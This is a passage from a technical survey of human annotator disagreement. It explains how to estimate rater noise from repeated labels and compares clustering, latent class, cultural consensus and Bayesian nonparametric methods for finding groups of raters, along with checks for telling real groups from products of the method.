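Repeated labels also make it possible to estimate how a panel would vote without its slips. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, define a rater's primary label as the one they would give most often if they judged an item repeatedly without remembering their answers. Each actual label departs from the primary one with some probability *f*. With two possible labels, raters contradict themselves when exactly one of two answers departs, so their rate of self-disagreement *r* is $2f(1-f)$, and therefore

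$$f = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2r}}{2}$$

In the offence task above, *r* was 25.6%, which makes *f* about 0.15. Even someone who knew every rater's primary label for every item would predict at most 85% of the labels correctly.

Few datasets contain enough repeats to estimate *f* for each item, so Gordon and colleagues group items by how contested they are. One of their datasets, from Google's Jigsaw unit, contains 1.8 million online comments that raters marked as toxic or not, with 100,696 repeated labels. On comments where 55% to 60% of raters chose the majority label, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so *f* is about 0.18.

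The next step corrects the votes. If a share $q^*$ of raters have "toxic" as their primary label, the share who actually vote "toxic" is $q = q^*(1-f) + (1-q^*)f$. Solving for $q^*$ gives

$$q^* = \frac{q-f}{1-2f}$$

The method adjusts a comment with six toxic votes out of ten to about 65% toxic. In their worked example, Gordon and colleagues keep the discarded labels in the total, giving 54% toxic, 28% non-toxic and 18% non-primary, with nearly the same ratio of toxic to non-toxic. If *f* is larger than the minority's share of the votes, the method sets that share to zero and treats the item as unanimous.

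Raters' primary labels for this comment split 65 to 35, almost as evenly as the 60 to 40 split in the labels they give, yet the stable share is only 39%. Two raters drawn at random from a large pool would disagree about the comment 48% of the time, and their primary labels would differ 45% of the time. Removing noise changes the total very little because noise makes some like-minded raters disagree but also makes some opposed raters agree by accident. The stable share is low because it accounts for all the disagreement that noise creates without subtracting the disagreement that noise prevents.

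Gordon and colleagues used the corrected votes to test a hypothetical classifier that always predicts the majority label. In the toxicity data, raters' labels on the comments this classifier called toxic were 71% "toxic" before the correction and 77% after it. Most of the disagreement therefore remained after they removed the estimated noise.

They checked the method on 2,662 cases in which a rater had labelled the same comment at least three times, taking the rater's most frequent answer as the primary label. The correction closed only 27% of the gap between the classifier's measured accuracy and its accuracy on these primary labels. The method also assumes that *f* is the same for every rater and comment in a group and that, when there are more than two possible labels, slips are spread evenly over the labels other than the primary one.

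For datasets without repeated labels, Gordon and colleagues estimate *f* by predicting each rater's labels from those of similar raters and counting the wrong predictions. They acknowledge that this method handles a rater's stable but unusual opinions badly, because no similar rater shares them. In a dataset of adult-content ratings, the method put *f* at 0.226 on average, compared with 0.054 from repeated labels. If that gap is typical, the method could count stable but unusual opinions as inconsistency.

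### When raters change

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had two raters mark which contrasts in research papers were annoying, with 80 items included again as hidden repeats. One rater gave the same label on 61 of the 80 and the other on 67. One of the raters marked 5.6% of the contrasts in papers from 2026 as annoying in the first batch and 10% in the second, which was labelled on another day. The rate was flat within each batch, so this rater's threshold probably moved between days.

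Whether raters label at the same time may matter even more. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) describes three raters who labelled 3,565 Setswana tweets in eight batches, over which their kappa fell by more than 32 points. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets they labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart. Agreement of 0.98 is so high that the raters may not have worked independently. Two of them also produced long runs of the same label, which suggests that they had stopped paying attention.

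Drift within one session can be rare when the task is easy. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) identifies only 18 people, out of 2,571 who each labelled 200 images, whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points from the first half to the second. Some harder judgements are fairly stable too. When raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rescored pairs of responses on a five-point scale after a long delay, with the two responses in reverse order, every new score was within one point of the original, though this is a looser standard than repeating the exact label.

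Raters may also change because they learn. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people look for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in dialogues. Each person labelled 30 texts, then about 175 others over two weeks, and then the first 30 again. On average, they kept 65% of their technique labels when they repeated the first 30 texts. Agreement (alpha) was 0.442 between the same person's two rounds, compared with 0.319 between different people in the first round and 0.327 in the second. Agreement between different people rose from 0.383 to 0.405 among psychologists and communication experts, but stayed at about 0.29 among the other raters.

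Many of the changes went in the same direction. Raters chose the label "labeling" 46% more often in the second round and "liking" 25% less often, which looks more like a shared change in how they defined the techniques than like noise. The later labels also made slightly better examples for a language model. But the researchers tested the model on labels that the same people had produced between the two rounds, so the gain may only show that the raters had come to share conventions.

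A rater can be more consistent on one part of a task than on another. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and assigned each segment a function, such as "exchange" or "return". The expert did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Kappa between rounds was 0.47 to 0.73 for the segment boundaries but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the functions, even though the expert had invented the labelling scheme. The study had only one rater, so it can't show how common this pattern is.

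Some projects now use repeated labels to decide which raters to trust. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (Cook, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2025) presents software that scores raters by combining within-rater agreement with agreement with others. Within-rater agreement alone is a poor measure of quality, since someone who answers "true" to everything repeats every label. Adding agreement with others helps to catch that person, but it also penalises raters who consistently hold a minority view, as CrowdTruth's weights do.

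Asking raters to review their old labels is an easier test than asking them to label again. In the inference data that Chew and colleagues analysed, four raters explained their labels and, two months later, judged everyone's labels and explanations without seeing who had written them. According to the fitted models, a typical rater rejected about 7% of their own labels, and raters were less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items. But a typical rater accepted about 90% of all labels and could accept several for the same item, so accepting an old label is weak evidence that the rater would choose it again.

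Chew and colleagues' evidence that some pairs of raters share a way of reading comes from the same data. Four raters form 16 combinations of labeller and judge, and in four of these the same person fills both roles. Some of the variation between pairs may therefore come from raters favouring their own reasoning. A panel of four is also too small to show whether any shared reading extends to a group.

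## How are groups of raters found from their labels?

Methods for finding groups all start from a table like A or B, with a row for each rater, a column for each item and gaps where a rater skipped an item. They divide the raters into groups, and most also estimate how each group would label each item. Depending on the method, two raters count as alike because they often choose the same label, because they seem to share a set of right answers, or because they have the same habits, such as strictness. A method designed to find one kind of likeness can completely miss another.

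### Clustering on pairwise agreement

The most direct approach is to measure how often each pair of raters agrees and group those who agree most. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) calculate Cohen's kappa for each pair from the items that both raters labelled. They subtract kappa from 1 to get a distance, which is 0 for raters who always agree and 1 for raters who agree no more than chance predicts. An algorithm such as k-means then divides the raters into a chosen number of clusters. K-means needs coordinates for each rater, and the rater's row of distances can serve as these. The algorithm gives each cluster a provisional centre, assigns every rater to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until no rater changes cluster. A majority vote within each cluster then gives that cluster's label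 for each item.

In one of their datasets, eleven people had judged the sentiment of texts in Nigerian Pidgin, and the method put them into clusters of three, three and five. Belay and colleagues set the number of clusters to the smallest number of labels that any item received, rather than basing it on the raters' behaviour, and prefer an odd number so that the clusters can't tie. Each Pidgin text had at least three labels, so the method formed three clusters. With at least five labels per text, it would have divided the same eleven people into five. The number of clusters is therefore not evidence of how many types of rater exist, although the clusters can still be useful for training models, as Belay and colleagues report for 40 datasets.

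By the same rule, the raters in tables A and B would form six clusters of one, because all six labelled every claim. Asking for two clusters is more informative. Every rater says "true" half the time, so in table A kappa is 1 within a trio and −1 between trios, and k-means returns the two trios. In table B, kappa is −0.2 for every pair, so all six raters are equally far apart. K-means minimises the total squared distance from raters to their cluster's centre, and this total is the same for all 31 ways of dividing the six raters into two groups. It still returns two clusters, but which two depends only on its starting point.

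Clusters based on agreement can also reflect only how strict the raters are. Suppose three raters rank a set of claims in the same order of credibility, but one accepts the top 20%, another the top 25% and the third the top 80%. Kappa is 0.86 between the first two and only 0.12 between the first and the third. A clustering algorithm would separate the third rater from the others, even though all three rank the claims identically.

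*Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) gives an example from real data, clustering 348 raters of English texts by features of how they labelled. Raters in the three resulting clusters said "yes" to 22%, 44% and 64% of texts on average. The researchers chose the number of clusters by silhouette score, which compares each rater's distance to their own cluster with their distance to the next nearest and runs from −1 to 1. For the Spanish raters, the score was higher for two clusters (0.465) than for three (0.355). They used three anyway, because one of the two clusters would have contained people who said "yes" to anything from 7% to 89% of texts. Using three is sensible for separating strict raters from lenient ones, but cutting a continuous range of strictness into three would produce much the same clusters. Grouping raters by how often they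 say "true" and how well they agree with everyone else would find no groups in table A, where all six raters have the same values on both.

Clustering can at least show that not all raters are trying to give the labels experts would give. Kairam and Heer (2016), in *Parting Crowds*, similarly grouped crowd workers and plotted them together with expert labels. No dataset had a single cluster surrounding the experts, and several groups each differed from the experts systematically.

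### Latent class analysis

Latent class analysis replaces distances with a model of how the labels came about. Each rater belongs to one of $C$ unobserved classes, and each class has its own probability of answering "true" to each item. Within a class, answers to different items are independent. If $\pi_c$ is the share of raters in class *c*, $\theta_{cj}$ is the probability that a member of that class calls item *j* true, and $y_{ij}$ is 1 for T and 0 for F, the likelihood of the whole table of labels is

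$$L = \prod_i \sum_c \pi_c \prod_j \theta_{cj}^{\,y_{ij}}(1-\theta_{cj})^{1-y_{ij}}$$

The product inside the sum is the probability of all of rater *i*'s answers if the rater belongs to class *c*. The sum averages this probability over the classes because the rater's class is unknown.

Maximising this directly is awkward, because the best values of $\theta$ depend on who is in which class and the other way round. The usual solution, expectation-maximisation, alternates between the two. Starting from a guess at $\pi$ and $\theta$, it calculates the probability that each rater belongs to each class:

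$$r_{ic} = \frac{\pi_c \prod_j \theta_{cj}^{\,y_{ij}}(1-\theta_{cj})^{1-y_{ij}}}{\sum_{c'} \pi_{c'} \prod_j \theta_{c'j}^{\,y_{ij}}(1-\theta_{c'j})^{1-y_{ij}}}$$

It then treats these probabilities as fractional memberships. The new $\pi_c$ is the average of $r_{ic}$ over all raters, and the new $\theta_{cj}$ is the share of "true" answers to item *j*, with each rater weighted by $r_{ic}$. No round can lower the likelihood, but the process may stop at a local maximum, so analysts repeat it from many starting points.

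Extra classes never make the best fit worse, so the likelihood alone can't settle how many there are. A common criterion is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for complexity:

$$\text{BIC} = k \ln R - 2\ln L$$

Here $R$ is the number of raters and $k$ is the number of parameters, which for ten items is 10 with one class and 21 with two. The model with the lowest BIC is preferred. In table A, the BIC is 101 with one class, 46 with two and 66 with three. In table B, it is 101 with one class and about 110 with two. The preferred model therefore separates the two trios in table A and has no groups in table B. However, BIC rests on large-sample theory, and six raters are generally too few to rely on it. The one-class model treats the sixty labels in table B as coin tosses, and would do so even if every rater had a stable quirk.

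The assumption that answers are independent within a class is a strong one. If some members are stricter than others, answers within the class will be correlated across items, and the analysis may add classes just to account for the difference in strictness.

Published examples of latent class analysis often group items instead of raters. Linzer and Lewis present a widely used program for the method in *poLCA*. Its manual, *Polytomous Variable Latent Class Analysis*, includes a dataset in which seven pathologists judged 118 slides for signs of cervical cancer. The slides are the rows and the pathologists are the columns, so the classes are groups of slides. The Dawid–Skene model, a standard way of combining labels, has the same structure. Its classes are the items' true categories, and each rater has a confusion matrix, which lists how often they give each label to items of each category.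 Tian Tian and Jun Zhu divide the categories further in *Uncovering the Latent Structures of Crowd Labeling*. For example, when people are asked whether a picture shows peach blossom, some recognise one variety much better than another, so each variety can form its own class.

To find classes of raters, the analyst has to swap the rows and columns, which makes estimation much harder. With two classes of pathologists, the analyst would have to estimate 236 answer probabilities from seven people's labels.

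Raters can also be grouped by their confusion matrices, which are more compact because they have the same few entries however many items there are. Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues (2020), in *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users*, cluster people this way and imagine three groups of students grading essays. "Accurate" graders give the correct grade, "extremal" ones give only the best and worst grades, and "contrarian" ones swap good grades for bad. These groups differ in how their labels relate to a correct answer that is the same for all of them. If such a model took the first trio's answers in table A as correct, the other trio would look like contrarians who get every claim wrong, though they may just hold a different view.

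### Cultural consensus theory

Anthropologists face a similar problem when they question people about a culture whose "right" answers they don't know. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) showed that agreement between people can be used to estimate both the answers and how much each person knows. The model assumes that one answer key applies to everyone, that people answer independently, and that all questions are equally hard. Rater *i* knows the answer to any question with probability $D_i$, called competence, and otherwise guesses among the $L$ options.

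Two raters give the same answer if both know it, or if at least one of them guesses and the answers happen to match. The probability of a match is therefore

$$M_{ik} = D_iD_k + \frac{1-D_iD_k}{L}$$

and solving for the product of the two competences gives

$$D_iD_k = \frac{L\,M_{ik}-1}{L-1}$$

Calculating the right-hand side doesn't require the answer key. One pair of raters gives one equation with two unknowns, but three raters form three pairs, which give enough equations to solve for all three competences. Suppose that on true-or-false items, rater 1 matches each of the other two 70% of the time, and those two match each other 62.5% of the time. The products of the paired competences are then 0.4, 0.4 and 0.25, and the only positive solution is a competence of 0.8 for rater 1 and 0.5 for each of the others. With more raters there are more equations than unknowns, so Romney and colleagues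 look for the competences that come closest to satisfying all the equations.

The competences then determine how much each vote counts. On a true-or-false item, rater *i*'s vote has the weight $\ln\frac{1+D_i}{1-D_i}$, which is 2.2 for a competence of 0.8 and 0.4 for a competence of 0.2. If the rater with competence 0.8 says "true" and the one with competence 0.2 says "false", the probability that "true" is correct is 86%.

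Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions of general knowledge. The competences they estimated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with the students' actual scores. The reconstructed answer key was right on 39 of the 40 questions. It missed the one about the star of *Spartacus*, whose name most students wrongly believed was Burton. With only four students, two good and two poor, the method recovered 37 answers. These four split evenly on ten questions, where a majority vote gives no answer, and the weighted votes were right on seven.

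### The check for a single key

If raters don't share an answer key, their competences are meaningless, so Romney and colleagues check this first. When raters do share a key, the corrected agreement of each pair is the product of their two competences, which are both positive, and a single dimension, competence, accounts for the whole agreement matrix apart from chance. Romney and colleagues therefore require every rater to have a positive value on the first dimension. They also require the first eigenvalue, which measures how much of the pattern that dimension accounts for, to be several times as large as the second. In the students' data, the first three eigenvalues were 13.95, 2.71 and 2.28, and all values on the first dimension were positive.

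With two possible answers, the corrected agreement is $2M_{ik}-1$. This is the same number you get by coding T as +1 and F as −1 and averaging the product of two raters' answers. The next table shows the eigenvalues for tables A and B. Each rater's similarity to themselves is set to 1, so the eigenvalues always add up to six. The last two rows include twenty added claims on which all six raters agree.

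| Data | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| Table A | 6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Table B | 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 0 |
| Table A with 20 unanimous claims | 4, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Table B with 20 unanimous claims | 4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 |

In table A, one dimension accounts for everything, so the table would pass perfectly if judged by size alone. But raters 1 to 3 have positive values on this dimension and raters 4 to 6 have negative ones, which the model rules out. An analyst who ignored the signs would conclude that all six raters know every answer but that half of them always give the opposite. Table B fails outright because every pair has a corrected agreement of −0.2, and three numbers can't all have negative products with one another.

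The unanimous claims make the data more realistic, since few projects consist only of ties. The first eigenvalue is now 4 in both tables, and every rater has a positive loading on the first dimension. Table A still has a second dimension, half as large, that separates the two trios. In table B the first eigenvalue is ten times the second, so the data pass as having a single answer key. The model then counts each rater's quirks as mistakes and gives all six a competence of 0.77. It still can't resolve the ten contested claims, because each has three equally weighted votes on either side.

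### Several answer keys

Later versions of the theory allow groups of raters to follow different keys. In *Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses* (Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder, 2014), the correlation between the answers $X_i$ and $X_k$ of two raters is

$$\rho(X_i,X_k) = \rho(X_i,T_i)\,\rho(X_k,T_k)\,\rho(T_i,T_k)$$

where $T_i$ is the key that rater *i* follows. The first two factors are the raters' correlations with their own keys, and the last is the correlation between the keys, which is 1 if they share one. In simulated data with three keys, Anders and colleagues find three sizeable eigenvalues followed by a sharp drop.

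The model also gives each rater two response biases, one that stretches or shrinks the rater's answers and one that shifts them up or down the scale. Neither bias changes the correlations between raters, so people who differ only in these biases don't get separate keys. This is an advantage over clustering on kappa, which separated three raters who ranked all claims identically.

Counting eigenvalues works less well when the keys are strongly related. If two trios of raters each know their own key perfectly, and the keys correlate at $\rho$, the two nonzero eigenvalues are $3(1+\rho)$ and $3(1-\rho)$. The keys in table A are exact opposites, so $\rho$ is −1 and only one nonzero eigenvalue remains. For two keys that agree on 80% of true-or-false items, $\rho$ is 0.6 and the eigenvalues are 4.8 and 1.2. The first is four times the second, and all raters have positive values on its eigenvector,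 so two real groups could be mistaken for one. Anders and colleagues therefore also fit the model with a given number of keys, simulate new data from it, and check whether the simulated eigenvalues resemble the real ones.

*Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2023) infers the number of groups from the data instead of fixing it in advance. It also predicts each group's answers to new items from numerical representations of the items' content, which helps when each rater has judged few items. In *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI Through the Lens of Cultural Consensus* (2024), Gürkan and Suchow applied a simpler version to a survey in which 2,105 American adults answered 62 questions about AI, and found four groups, of 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 people. The smallest group was consistently the most positive and the group of 218 consistently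 the most negative. People who differ only in their enthusiasm for AI could also produce that pattern, so at least these two groups are weak evidence of different kinds of opinion.

Latent class analysis finds subgroups, and the answer probabilities of each class describe its beliefs quite directly. Gürkan and Suchow's argument that the method can't infer what a subgroup's members believe therefore seems too harsh. Consensus theory adds estimates of how closely each member follows the group's answer key and of the member's response biases.

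### Schools of thought

*Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought* (Yuandong Tian and Jun Zhu, 2012) presents a model that uses no answer key. It is meant for tasks with several reasonable answers, where a careful rater may still disagree with most others. Each task is a set of items. For example, raters might see twelve photographs and mark which ones contain a computer. The model assumes that reliable raters tend to give answers that many others also give, and that clear tasks produce a few large groups of answers instead of many small ones.

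For each task, Tian and Zhu measure the squared distance $d_{ik}$ between the answers of every two raters and convert it into a probability that they belong to the same group:

$$P_{ik} = \frac{1}{1+\exp(\beta d_{ik}+\beta_0)}$$

The constants $\beta$ and $\beta_0$ come from a model of how answers scatter around the centre of a group. Adding up a rater's probabilities over all raters gives the expected size of the rater's group, without ever deciding who is in it. Tian and Zhu put these sizes into a table with a row for each rater and a column for each task, and approximate each entry by a product:

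$$s_{it} \approx \lambda_i \mu_t$$

The rater's number $\lambda_i$ measures reliability and the task's number $\mu_t$ measures clarity.

They tried this on 402 crowd workers who each completed nine tasks: three on finding objects in photographs, four on counting objects and two on choosing beautiful pictures. The products reproduced the table of group sizes with a relative error of 0.27. The clearest task was counting five people, and the least clear was counting apples half hidden among branches. Averaging the answers of the ten most reliable workers gave counts of 65, 5, 8 and 26; the correct counts were 65, 5, 8 and 27. Averaging the answers of all workers gave 53.7, 5.0, 9.9 and 22.9, which was much worse on three of the four tasks.

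The method worked well as a filter for careless work. It is less suited to finding rater types, because it forms groups separately within each task and keeps only their sizes. If each claim in tables A and B is a task, every rater belongs to a group of three on every claim, and the two tables give identical results. Treating all ten claims as one task would reveal the two groups of three in table A, so the result depends on how the analyst groups claims into tasks.

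The model also handles minority schools poorly, although it is meant to accommodate them. In one counting task, a picture contained 65 human-shaped drawings, and a small group of workers answered zero, presumably because they thought that drawings are not humans. Their reading is defensible, but Tian and Zhu note that their method always ranks this group below the workers who answered 65, because it is smaller.

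### Models that infer the number of groups

A Dirichlet process lets an analyst estimate the number of groups along with the rest of the model. It assigns a probability to each way of dividing raters into groups, as if the raters were placed one at a time. After *n* raters have been placed, the next one joins an existing group of size $n_k$ with probability $n_k/(n+\alpha)$ and starts a new group with probability $\alpha/(n+\alpha)$. Larger groups are therefore more likely to gain members, and a larger $\alpha$ tends to produce more groups. Fitting the model to the labels then shifts probability towards the divisions that explain them well.

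The starting assumptions still affect how many groups are found. With $\alpha = 1$ and ten raters, the process produces 2.9 groups on average before anyone has labelled anything, and puts everyone into one group only 10% of the time. Many labels will outweigh this, but with few labels the number of groups may depend more on $\alpha$ than on the raters. *A Nonparametric Bayesian Item Response Modeling Approach for Clustering Items and Individuals* (Hu, Ma and Paek, 2020) instead uses a mixture of finite mixtures, in which the analyst assigns probabilities to the number of groups directly. Its model groups people and items at the same time.

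The meaning of the groups depends on the model to which the process is attached. Often this is an item response model, which predicts each answer from characteristics of the person and the item. Mignemi and Manolopoulou (2024), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Models for Multiple Raters*, treat a rating as the sum of the true score of the person or thing rated, the rater's severity and an error. They let raters cluster by severity and reliability. *Mixture polarization in inter-rater agreement analysis* (2023) similarly places a Dirichlet process over rater effects and derives an index of how polarised the raters are. In Mignemi and Manolopoulou's model, each person or thing rated has one true score shared by all raters, so the groups differ in response style and not in which items they rate higher. The model would find no groups in table A, where all six raters are equally severe.

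### Ten raters and 3,000 comments

In *Modeling Multi-Rater Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT*, Cucco, Fontanella and colleagues (2026) built a model that allows groups of raters to disagree about the items themselves. Ten raters each judged whether 3,000 social media comments about immigration were racist. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.389. All ten judged 23.8% of the comments not racist and 5.2% racist. Individual raters called between 379 and 1,575 comments racist.

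In their model, every comment has a separate severity score for each group of raters. The probability that rater *i* calls comment *j* racist is

$$P(y_{ij}=1) = \Phi(\lambda_i\,\theta_{j,g(i)} - \gamma_i)$$

where $\theta_{j,g(i)}$ is the comment's severity in the eyes of the rater's group, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the rater's answers depend on it, and $\gamma_i$ is a threshold that is high for raters who are reluctant to call anything racist. The function $\Phi$, the cumulative normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. A Dirichlet process determines the number of groups, and each rater belongs to exactly one.

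The model divided the raters into groups of six and four. The two sets of severity scores correlated at 0.60, so the groups agreed about most comments. The comments they disagreed about more often contained political terms and combined opinion with veiled hostility.

Strictness can't explain this division, because both groups contained reluctant and ready raters. Thresholds ran from −0.09 to 2.03 in the larger group and from −0.12 to 1.68 in the smaller one. The difference between the groups is also fairly large. With thresholds set aside, the published estimates imply that two raters' underlying judgements correlate at about 0.72 on average if they belong to the same group and about 0.43 if they don't.

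Cucco and colleagues conclude that a single scale of severity is not enough. They compared two models, and the one that allowed the groups' scores to correlate predicted the labels much better than the one that did not. But this only shows that the groups have a lot in common, and they report no comparison with a model that has one scale for everyone. The Dirichlet process could have put all ten raters into one group and didn't, which is some evidence for their conclusion. However, the model could not represent a rater who fell between groups. Even if the ten raters had given political context ten different weights along a continuous range, it would have had to assign each of them to one group.

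Because every rater judged all 3,000 comments, the standard error of the agreement rate between any two of them is less than one percentage point. The study is therefore strong evidence that some of these ten people judged more alike than others. But each rater judged each comment only once, so the study can't show whether the pattern would last.

Ten people also provide little information about raters in general. Even if they were a random sample, four out of ten would be compatible with a population share from 12% to 74%. Cucco and colleagues point out that the ten had similar social backgrounds, and Mignemi and Manolopoulou warn that very small samples of raters may not represent their population. A panel this small would also easily miss rare types. If one person in ten belonged to some further type, a random panel of ten would include none of them 35% of the time and exactly one 39%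 of the time, and a single member of a type can't be distinguished from a rater with a personal quirk.

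## How can real groups be told from products of the method?

K-means returns as many groups of raters as an analyst asks for, even from data like table B that contain none. Suppose nine raters judge ten claims, whose doubtfulness is scored 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. Each rater has a personal threshold and calls any claim that scores above it false. The thresholds are also evenly spaced, from 0.1 for the strictest rater to 0.9 for the most lenient. The strictest calls nine claims false, the next eight, and so on down to one. Neighbours on this scale differ on exactly one claim, so no gap divides the raters into groups.

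K-means still divides the nine raters into a "strict" group (thresholds 0.1 to 0.4), which calls 75% of the claims false on average, and a "lenient" group (0.5 to 0.9), which calls 30% false. The rater at 0.4 differs on three claims from the rater at 0.1, who is in the same group, but on only one from the rater at 0.5, who is in the other group. Moving the rater at 0.5 to the strict group would fit the data equally well.

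Letting the data choose the number of groups doesn't help. If the distance between two raters is the number of claims on which they differ, the silhouette score is 0.54 for two clusters and 0.47 for three, so an analyst would choose two. The two-cluster score is also above 0.5, the threshold that *Voices in a Crowd* (Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas, 2024) uses for moderately good clusters. Silhouette scores can't be calculated for a single cluster, and methods that fix the number of clusters beforehand, like that of Belay and colleagues, usually can't return just one.

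Statistical models of clusters have the same problem. In *Entia Non Sunt Multiplicanda*, Toffalini, Girardi and colleagues (2022) simulated 200 people from a single population, with eight measures that correlated at 0.3. A mixture model with the number of clusters chosen by BIC produced between two and four clusters in all 1,000 runs. Such clusters generally differ only in scoring low, middling or high on every measure, much like strict and lenient raters. They also reviewed 191 psychological studies that had grouped people by clustering. None concluded that there was only one cluster, and a third never tested that possibility. In 48% of the studies, the main difference between clusters was an overall high or low score, which Toffalini and colleagues regard as a warning sign.

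### What each check rules out

Shuffling the labels shows what a method would find by chance. For each item, the analyst randomly reassigns the labels among the raters who judged it. This preserves how contested each item was but removes any consistency in how each rater labels. If the method finds equally distinct groups in the shuffled labels, the original groups are not evidence of real rater types.

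*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) applies this check, with 5,000 shuffles, to the explanations that raters wrote for their labels. On average, differences between raters accounted for 3.9% of the variance in features of the explanations in one dataset and 12.9% in another, compared with less than 1% after shuffling. This shows that the raters had consistent habits, but not that they formed groups. The nine raters with evenly spaced thresholds would also pass the check, because shuffling would order them perfectly from strict to lenient only about once in 32 million attempts.

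An analyst can guard against groups that only fit chance patterns in the data by hiding some labels, forming groups from the rest, and predicting each hidden label from the other members of the rater's group. Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019) used a similar test in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*. They repeated an analysis of brain scans and symptoms that had led earlier researchers to propose four subtypes of depression. In their 187 patients, the best combination of brain measures correlated at 0.99 with the best combination of symptoms, but the average correlation was 0.07 in patients held back from the analysis.

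But groups can improve predictions without being real. If the nine raters judged new claims spread evenly over the scale, a majority vote of the whole panel would mispredict 22% of individual labels. Separate votes for the strict and lenient groups would mispredict 11%, and votes within three groups of three would mispredict 7%. If the raters formed real types, further splitting would stop helping once each type had its own group, but here the errors keep falling until every rater is in a group of one.

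Another check is to group the raters separately on each half of the items and see whether the groups match. This rules out groups that depend on a few odd items. The usual measure is the adjusted Rand index, which counts the pairs of raters that both groupings put together or both keep apart. It is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for a match no better than chance. If we assign alternate claims to each half, only the rater at 0.5 changes groups. The index is 0.55, because on such a small panel one move affects 8 of the 36 pairs. Dinga and colleagues also warn that group membership can be stable even when there are no real clusters.

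Halves of one dataset usually share its topics and wording, so a grouping also needs testing on new material. If raters split into two groups over claims about vaccines, their labels on claims about taxes would help show whether they differ in how they judge truth or only in what they believe about vaccines. Repeating the sessions rules out groups caused by a passing mood or a misread instruction. The nine raters would pass both checks if they were strict in general and stayed that way.

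### Types or a continuum?

A continuum can thus pass every one of these checks. Correlations between labels can't distinguish it from types either. Suppose there are two types of rater, with shares $\pi$ and $1-\pi$ of the population, and their probabilities of calling item *j* true differ by $\delta_j$. If answers are independent within each type, the covariance between the answers to items *j* and *k* is

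$$\text{cov}(y_j, y_k) = \pi(1-\pi)\,\delta_j\,\delta_k$$

A continuous trait that shifts the answers to each item in proportion to $\delta_j$ produces exactly the same pattern. Eigenvalues only show how many dimensions the pattern has, not whether raters bunch together along a dimension or spread out evenly.

A more direct test is to fit a continuous-trait model and compare its predictions with those of a model with groups. For the strictness example, such a model could be

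$$P(\text{rater } i \text{ calls item } j \text{ false}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-a_j(\theta_i-b_j))}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the rater's strictness, $b_j$ is the strictness at which a rater is equally likely to say "true" or "false", and $a_j$ is how sharply the item separates raters. If two types exist, knowing a rater's exact position should add almost nothing to knowing their type. For the nine raters it adds a lot, because their exact thresholds predict every new label, whereas two groups get 11% wrong.

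Analysts can also simulate data without groups and check whether clustering produces equally distinct clusters. *A hierarchical clustering approach to identify repeated enrollments in web survey data* simulates independent answers, which makes sense when looking for people who signed up twice. For rater types, this test is too easy to pass, because differences in strictness alone make raters' answers to different items correlate.

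Dinga and colleagues used a harder standard. They repeatedly drew 187 points from a single two-dimensional bell curve with the same correlations as their data, and clustered each set the same way. The real patients had seemed to form three clusters, but the simulated data, which had no clusters, gave results at least as distinct 45% of the time by one index and 19% of the time by another. The clusters in *Distinct Biotypes of Visual Perception in Major Depressive Disorder* did pass this kind of test, as they were more distinct than clusters found in data simulated from a bell curve and in shuffled data.

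Raters who don't form types can still produce more distinct clusters than a bell curve does. Splitting a bell curve in half accounts for 64% of the variance in people's positions, while splitting an even spread in half accounts for 75%. Raters with evenly spaced thresholds could therefore exceed the bell curve's figure with no gap between groups.

### Sarle's bimodality coefficient

Once every rater has a position on a scale, the analyst can check whether the positions form two peaks. A quick measure is Sarle's bimodality coefficient, which Pfister, Schwarz and colleagues (2013), in *Good things peak in pairs*, give as

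$$b = \frac{g^2+1}{k+\dfrac{3(n-1)^2}{(n-2)(n-3)}}$$

where $n$ is the number of raters, $g$ is the skewness of their positions and $k$ is the excess kurtosis, which is negative when positions are spread flat or gather at both ends. In a large sample, an even spread gives 5/9, or about 0.555. Researchers take higher values as a sign of two peaks.

A long tail can easily raise the bimodality coefficient, even when the data have only one peak. An exponential distribution, which has a single peak at one end, scores 5/9 (about 0.555), which is the threshold. Pfister and colleagues give an example of 100 values with one peak that scores well above the threshold, and higher than a similar set with a real second peak. Two equally large groups with bell-shaped distributions show two peaks once their averages are more than two standard deviations apart, but they exceed the threshold only if the averages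 are at least 3.7 standard deviations apart.

The bimodality coefficient also works badly for small panels. A panel with three raters at each end of the scale scores only 0.34, even though no division could be clearer. With five at each end, the score is 0.57. Pfister and colleagues add that the coefficient has no known sampling distribution, so it doesn't provide a proper significance test. They suggest using it together with the dip test.

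Different methods can give very different results on the same data. In *A Unified Comparison of Stimulus-Driven, Endogenous Mandatory and 'Free Choice' Saccades*, a study of eye movements, the bimodality coefficient exceeded 0.555 for 45 of 180 reaction-time distributions, while a model comparison selected two components over one for 117. Both counts could be wrong, because long tails can distort the results of either method.

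As with table A, raters who vary along a continuum can look like two types if every claim divides them at the same point. If all ten claims had scores between 0.41 and 0.49, the four strictest of the nine raters would call every claim false and the other five would call none false, even though the nine thresholds would still be evenly spaced. Researchers run this risk when they study only the most contested items.

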